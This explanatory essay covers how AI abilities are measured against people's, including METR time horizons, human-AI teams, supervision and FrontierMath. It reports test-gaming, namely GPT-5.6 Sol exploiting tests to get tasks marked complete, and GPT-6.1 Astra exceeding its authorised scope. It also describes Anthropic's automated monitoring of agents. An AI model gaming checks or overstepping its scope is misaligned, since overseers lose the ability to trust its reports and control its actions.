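METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

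Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the human time at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
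|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

Headlines of "16 hours" and "10 minutes" could therefore describe the same model. The 50% figure may suit a programmer who can run the model's code and try again if it fails. A firm that files its accounts without checking them needs a figure closer to the 99% one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

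The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks, but that doesn't mean it had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

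### The series to 2026

METR's estimates have risen quickly. The first four in the table come from January 2026, before a correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
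| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. This change alone raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is nearer seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year.

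The trend seems more dependable than the individual time horizons. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another.

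ErnestScribbler also found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's human times come only from people who finished, much as ARC Prize's baseline came only from successful players. Counting the failures raises the estimated human time for hard tasks, so models that complete them get longer horizons. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. This possible bias remains untested, and it could make the doubling time wrong as well.

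Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a machine either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may reflect this flat stretch.

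METR was running out of suitable tasks at the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and from May it described measurements above 16 hours on its tracker as unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound.

### When a model cheats

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model so often exploited the tests to get tasks marked as complete instead of doing the work.

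| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

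Counting cheating as failure is right when testing high-level logical control. A bookkeeper who enters a £90 adjustment just to make the columns agree has passed the check but abandoned the goal of keeping accurate accounts. However, the low figure may understate Sol's competence, because Sol might have been able to do honestly the tasks it cheated on. Its result is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't keep to its goals than that it can't handle longer tasks.

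### Shorter horizons on real research

Records from inside AI companies give a very different impression. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its models completed its researchers' tasks, grouped by task length. That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the figures as flat, and as showing that the models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

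OpenAI released a longer data series in November. Naam uses it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. Naam no longer describes OpenAI's horizon simply as flat, but says it grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

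He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures being compared use the same success rate, so the difference between 50% and 80% horizons does not explain the gap.

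Part of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR times professionals who are new to each task. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, so the same work could count as two hours in METR's tests and 12 minutes inside the company. If that full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to about threefold.

METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real research requests can be vague, depend on an earlier conversation, or have no definite end point. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, which code can pass even when it is too untidy to use.

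The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an extrapolation. METR had not measured the newest models on tasks this long, and the estimate could be well off if the link between the index and the horizon weakens for them. Because the company data do not come from a fixed test, researchers may hand over harder or vaguer work of the same length as models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests covers some of this, but a changing mix of tasks could still affect the trend.

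METR's horizon is the better guide to what a model can do when someone has defined the job and a way to check the result. The company figures are closer to what happens when a colleague hands over a job in the middle of a project. Neither measure shows how often a skilled person would succeed in the same conditions. A new employee given a vague request and no chance to ask about it might also fail more than one time in five.

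### Newer horizons and tasks that need judgement

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a narrower measure, in which the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. It puts Astra's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes on this measure only by the end of the decade.

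This figure is not directly comparable to METR's hours because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a model can now do a fair amount of planning internally, before writing any of it into the context. Astra's gains were especially clear on problems that require several steps in sequence, which earlier models handled badly without written reasoning.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The exponential trend continues on some of the tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

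The update also includes tasks on which people still did better. Models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing a test involves deciding what is worth finding out and foreseeing how the plan might go wrong, which are parts of control that the Tower of Hanoi leaves out. The test-design result depends on the opinion of METR's employees, but there may be no better way to score such work yet.

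Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the difference. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. This is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. If that is the cause, the human lead should be largest where feedback is slowest, and better ways to score judgement could reduce it.

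Some experiments give models longer, messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The programme treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four largest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Running a café can reveal failures that no puzzle would, but there is no human manager running the same café under the same conditions for comparison.

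## Who sets the goals and corrects the course when people and machines work together

People who expect humans to keep the lead in high-level logical control often imagine that the machine will do the work while a person chooses the goal and steps in when something goes wrong. Designers have argued about how to divide such work since the 1950s. Records of people and machines working together can show whether this arrangement improves the result, which tests of each working separately cannot.

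### Fitts's list

The best-known division of work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) listed what each did better. The list is named after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. On reasoning, it lists people as better at improvising, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement, and machines as better at routine work and reasoning deductively, which includes calculation.

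Designers used the list for function allocation, or deciding which parts of a system to automate. If they followed it literally, they would give each function to whichever did it better, the human or the machine. For example, a computer might work out that two aircraft will pass too close together, and a controller might decide which one should turn.

The list compared people with "present-day" machines, so it was not a claim that the division was permanent. The best models now do about as well as the people tested, or better, at card sorting and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which both require inductive reasoning. It is harder to tell whether machines have caught up in judgement, because the list does not define it.

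Later critics objected to the method as well as to particular items. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them item by item is a mistake. Once a job is described precisely enough for the comparison, engineers can usually build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to favour the machine. Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in 2002 that automating one part of a job changes the rest. If a model enters all the invoices, for example, the bookkeeper must now check entries she did not make.

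Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, while the operator's skill fades from lack of practice. Fitts and his co-authors had already urged caution about relying on people to monitor complex automatic machines. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society describes people as poor watchkeepers and calls the idea that machines should monitor people a cornerstone of modern system design. People now often claim nearly the opposite role for humans.

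Researchers still use Fitts' list. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a physical task in which a person and a robot shared control of position and force. The list may still work well for a task with a few stable parts, but directing a long search for an error is harder to divide between a person and a machine.

### Advanced chess

Chess players have long directed machines that came to play better than they did. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a new format called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 in advanced chess because the programs removed much of his advantage in calculation.

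In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and engines. Kasparov later wrote that teams of people and engines dominated even the strongest engines playing alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, although some of their opponents were grandmasters with their own engines. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the engines to look deeply into the right positions. Directing engines this way is a form of high-level control, and it apparently mattered more than chess skill.

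Teams of people and chess engines gradually lost their advantage over engines alone, and no single match marks the end of it. One such team won a large freestyle event as late as 2014. But engines kept improving, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled one usually chose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws, so people have little chance to show that they add anything.

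In chess, human direction remained useful for well over a decade after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. Other kinds of work may follow a different timetable. Chess also has a fixed goal, so its history covers how to pursue a goal but not which one to choose.

### When combining people and AI helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, people or AI. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

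| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better side alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. It did beat people working alone, so a firm that gives its staff an AI system may see their results improve without finding out that the system would have done better without them.

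The gain on creative tasks is uncertain, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the average gain was not clearly above zero. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current models, so a firm cannot use the averages to predict what it will get from a system it buys today. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the machine is better alone is more likely to last, because it has a simple explanation.

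In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with only 69%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who do a task poorly are also poor at supervising an AI that does it. People who were barely better than guessing at fake reviews could not reliably tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

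Even a good supervisor can make a very accurate machine worse. In an invented example, a supervisor checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reverses 90% of the machine's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

| | Weaker machine | Stronger machine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before checking | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong answers the supervisor corrects | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Right answers the supervisor spoils | 40 | 49 |
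| Right answers after checking | 940 | 949 |

The same supervisor raises the weaker machine's total by 140 right answers but lowers the stronger machine's by 31. Overruling a yes-or-no decision helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases, and cases where it is probably wrong become harder to find as it improves. This may have happened in chess. A supervisor can avoid some of the damage by investigating a doubtful answer before reversing it, but that takes time.

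### Newer studies of joint work

People can also lose the benefit of a good machine by asking it the wrong things. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full description. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever methods they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answers. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model might ask better questions.

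Skilled workers, too, can misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up but could not measure it well, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The original slowdown is therefore not a guide to current tools. The misjudgement may outlast it, and is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports that AI companies collect from their staff.

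### What "leading" AI research means

AI research is the most closely watched case of people and machines working together, because companies use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

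At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also find the problem and decide what work to do. The bookkeeper would tell an AL3 system which search to run next. She would ask an AL4 system to find the missing £90 and then check its answer. An AL5 system would detect that the ledger was £90 out, decide that the error was worth finding, and correct it without her.

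According to the index, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. The word "leads" is therefore slightly misleading, because a person still supplies the goal, as Campbell (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent bias in Claude's ratings would distort the 26% figure more than the direction of change. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but outsiders cannot check how large that change is.

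OpenAI similarly announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intervention might mean correcting a bad plan or only answering a question, so the figure is a rough guide to how often the system goes off course. But a system that needs help in most of its longer successful tasks does not yet reliably correct its own course.

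### What people still contribute to the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to AI that assists researchers rather than AI working by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the finding as human researchers remaining in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

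Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the public version contains only the part of the case that METR could share. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

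Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the doubling in the pace of progress. Self-reports may be inflated, but part of the gap could also come from the work that people still do at their old speed. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

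Under Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for machines with several processors, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI does part of the work 12 times faster, that part must take up about 55% of the original time for the overall speed to double. The other 45% then takes up most of the remaining time, and even an infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2. The calculation is only an illustration, since progress also depends on computing power and on which experiments people choose. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

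Human review can be a bottleneck even where humans have no advantage over machines. People may review code because they are better at it than a machine, or because the company will not yet let a machine approve its own work. Amdahl's law describes the delay in either case.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the human advantage lies, for now, in research taste, a sense of which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end. Part of this advantage appears to be shrinking, based on the company's own figures. When its best model and a human researcher each chose the next step in a research session, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of a known performance gap between two AI systems, while two human researchers closed 23%.

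Both results are about how to pursue an aim that people had already chosen. A numerical score also gives agents rapid feedback, which suits a system that can try many ideas. Agents have done less well at research without such a score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The agents could evidently carry out a research project, but they did not produce research that specialists would accept.

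Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be demanding judges. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives, most of them written by people. The rejections would be stronger evidence of a human advantage if other researchers, new to the two questions, had satisfied the same judges.

### Setting goals, having permission, and keeping to them

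People set the priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not show that machines would set worse ones, because a machine may be able to choose good goals without being allowed to. An experienced bookkeeper may know better than her employer which accounts need an audit, but the employer decides because he owns the firm. Companies may likewise keep a person in charge, even after a machine's choices become better, because someone has to answer for the result. The absence of AL5 work at Anthropic could therefore reflect limits on what Claude can do, on what Anthropic allows, or both.

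To measure the ability itself, researchers have to let both people and machines choose, then see how the choices turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 specialists in language technology to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some from other specialists and some from a language model. Each spent over 100 hours on their project, and reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the finished work.

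In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the written proposals had judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones. Once people had carried out the ideas, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the comparison needs repeating with newer models. Still, it shows why a promising proposal is weak evidence of good judgement about goals. METR's poor opinion of the tests that newer models designed supports the same conclusion, though its comparison was less formal.

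Keeping to a goal that someone else has set is a separate ability. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system that plans well can still exceed its authorised scope, because good planning also helps it go where it has no permission to go. Time horizons do not measure this ability well, since a long horizon shows that a model can finish a task but not that it will stay within the task's limits.

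A person who directs a machine is useful even when the machine plans better, as long as the person can notice when the machine exceeds its instructions. People break instructions too, but nobody seems to have measured how often employees exceed their authority in the same tasks and conditions.

### How well people supervise

A person who supervises a machine has to notice its errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, makes this harder. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

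| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A bookkeeper whose model has booked a thousand refunds correctly would have the same reason to check the next one less closely. The study measured how people respond to bad advice, so improvements in AI since 2023 do not make it out of date. More reliable systems might even strengthen the habit of trusting them.

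People at work also adapt how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. That is a sensible use of limited attention if they interrupt at the right moments, but the figures do not measure whether they do.

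With enough agents, no group of people can watch them all. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review by machine, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

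People at Anthropic still have the authority to correct the agents, but they see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and software selects which ones. How much control they have depends on how many serious errors the software misses. The blocking rate doesn't measure this, because a low rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor is poor. Anthropic could find out by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many reach a person and how many of those the person recognises.

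## Judging whether today's boundary will last

Even a fair comparison between people and machines describes only the date on which someone made it. To claim that people will still be ahead in five years, a speaker needs a reason to expect the gap to stay open. Five steps help to test such a claim:

1. Date the claim, and name the systems behind it.
2. Find out what explains the gap.
3. Ask what would close the gap, and whether anyone is working on that.
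4. Look at what happened to similar gaps.
5. Restate the claim as a forecast, with a test, a date and a probability.

Roitblat argues in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* that computers will lag behind people "for some time" on problems that need divergent thinking, common sense or creativity. In one of his examples, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and the question is how many socks someone must take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many people start calculating with the ratio, but the answer is three because there are only two colours. To find it, they have to drop one way of looking at the problem and try another, as the bookkeeper did when she stopped looking for swapped digits.

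Roitblat adapted the article from his 2020 book, so he had machines older than ChatGPT in mind. He argues that machines lag on these puzzles because most machine learning depends on measuring how close the system is to its goal, and the puzzles often give no sign of progress until the answer appears. A system could close the gap by trying several ways of representing a problem and checking where each leads. Models that reason in writing can now do this. The most similar gap was on the ARC grid puzzles, where machines went from failure to near-perfect scores.

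His claim has no end date, so nobody can score it. A testable version would give the probability that, in December 2027, educated adults will still beat the best AI system on 50 new puzzles of this kind. The puzzles have to be new because the sock problem appears in many books and on many websites.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known rule about which human abilities machines will match first comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has had far longer to refine these skills than abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning feels hard because people are not very good at it yet.

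If Moravec was right, his paradox counts against a lasting human lead in much of high-level logical control. Checking a long argument is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, so machines should master it early. Animals also choose goals and notice what matters, so these skills are much older, and humans might keep their lead in them longer.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turns the idea into a rule of thumb that the more the best people outperform the average person after equal training, the sooner machines will take over the task. A wide spread suggests that natural selection has not perfected the skill. Erdil expected abstract reasoning in mathematics and research, software engineering, and arts such as novel-writing to be automated early. AI has since progressed quickly in mathematics and programming. Fiction is a more doubtful case. In November 2026, thezvi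 still called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196*, though that is one blogger's judgement.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers ignore most tasks. They have little interest in those that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or those that are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are those where people and machines differ, so they seem to confirm the paradox automatically. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

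Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task has fixed rules and gives fast, accurate feedback. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. His explanation fits the tests of control better than Moravec's. Machines caught up quickly in games that confirm each completed level, but they still did badly when METR asked them to design useful new tests.

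### The AI effect

People sometimes stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Historians call this the AI effect, and a popular version defines AI as whatever machines haven't done yet. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for instance, critics said it had won by brute-force calculation and did not understand chess. Someone who always responds like this can never be proved wrong, because they won't count anything a machine does as evidence of intelligence.

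Some changes of definition are honest, however. Many people had assumed that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would also reason well about other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that chess was a poorer test of general reasoning than they had thought. An honest critic can explain what the old test failed to measure, apply the new standard to people too, say in advance what result would meet it, and still accept the old result. A critic who is just moving the goalposts tends to introduce the new standard after the machine has won, and to leave it vague.

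A recent case is harder to classify. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* accepts that this result was new knowledge. Its writer had treated new mathematical or scientific knowledge as the highest bar for AI, but wanted to know, as a control, whether older models could have done the same. If they could, the success might reflect more searching, better prompts or an unusually easy problem. A mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result.

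It is fair to ask for a control, because OpenAI's announcement implied that its newest model was more capable than earlier ones. But a control would not restore the human lead, because if an older model could also find the disproof, machines had this ability earlier than anyone noticed. The reproduction is also weaker evidence than an independent discovery, since the mathematician already knew the conjecture was false.

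### FrontierMath Tier 4 in numbers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Most of its authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research and reduced it to an answer that a program can check. Epoch once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"). Fourteen months after Tier 4 launched, AI systems had solved every problem at least once.

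| Date | Best model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | About 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The October score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the next two from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the June score from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

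The jump from 38% to 88% partly reflects a better test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven removed in June 2026. Before then, a model could have solved a faulty problem and lost the mark because the stored answer was wrong. The revised test has 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones.

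The correction cannot explain the whole rise. At launch, o4-mini solved three of the 48 private problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, and had been wrongly marked as failing each one, its score would have been only 15 out of 41, or 37%. Its real score was probably far closer to 5%.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. If this had helped its models much, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 (50%). Astra must have solved at least 19 of the 20 withheld problems, so access to the others does not explain its score either.

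The test checks only the final answer, and models had sometimes reached answers through numerical shortcuts. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch's standard prompt also advises models to start with a plan, revise it, and try another approach if an answer fails its checks. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can follow this advice on a hard problem, but weaker evidence that it would work this way unprompted.

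### Problems a machine can sometimes solve

A machine may trail humans because it never finds the right idea or because it finds it only occasionally. Greg Burnham's team at Epoch AI tried to separate these cases in October 2025 using the easier FrontierMath problems, Tiers 1 to 3. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Across all recorded models and runs, 57% had been solved at least once. A gap should close sooner when machines already find the right idea occasionally, because the next model only has to become more reliable.

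A model's repeated failure on a problem does not prove that it cannot solve it. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each right. It will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch tried ten unsolved problems 132 times each without success, which is too few to detect a success rate this low.

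Epoch guessed that about 20% of the FrontierMath problems were too hard for the models of 2025, after allowing for errors in up to 10%. A later review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some that seemed too hard for machines may have had wrong reference answers.

### Tests with room left

Epoch AI released a much harder test in September 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by Erdős that nobody had solved by August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. Each system gets $300 of computing per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

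| Work | Latest result |
|---|---|
| 68 unsolved Erdős problems | 3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 35% (October 2026) |
| 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work | "Not yet" able to automate Epoch (October 2026) |

Astra solved two of the Erdős problems, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. One 18-page AI-generated proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean because the programmers first had to formalise a deep result that the paper could cite.

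The score of 3% does not show a human lead, because Bloom chose only unsolved problems, on which people's score was zero. The test measures how far machines have gone beyond published mathematics. It may already be out of date, because in November thezvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

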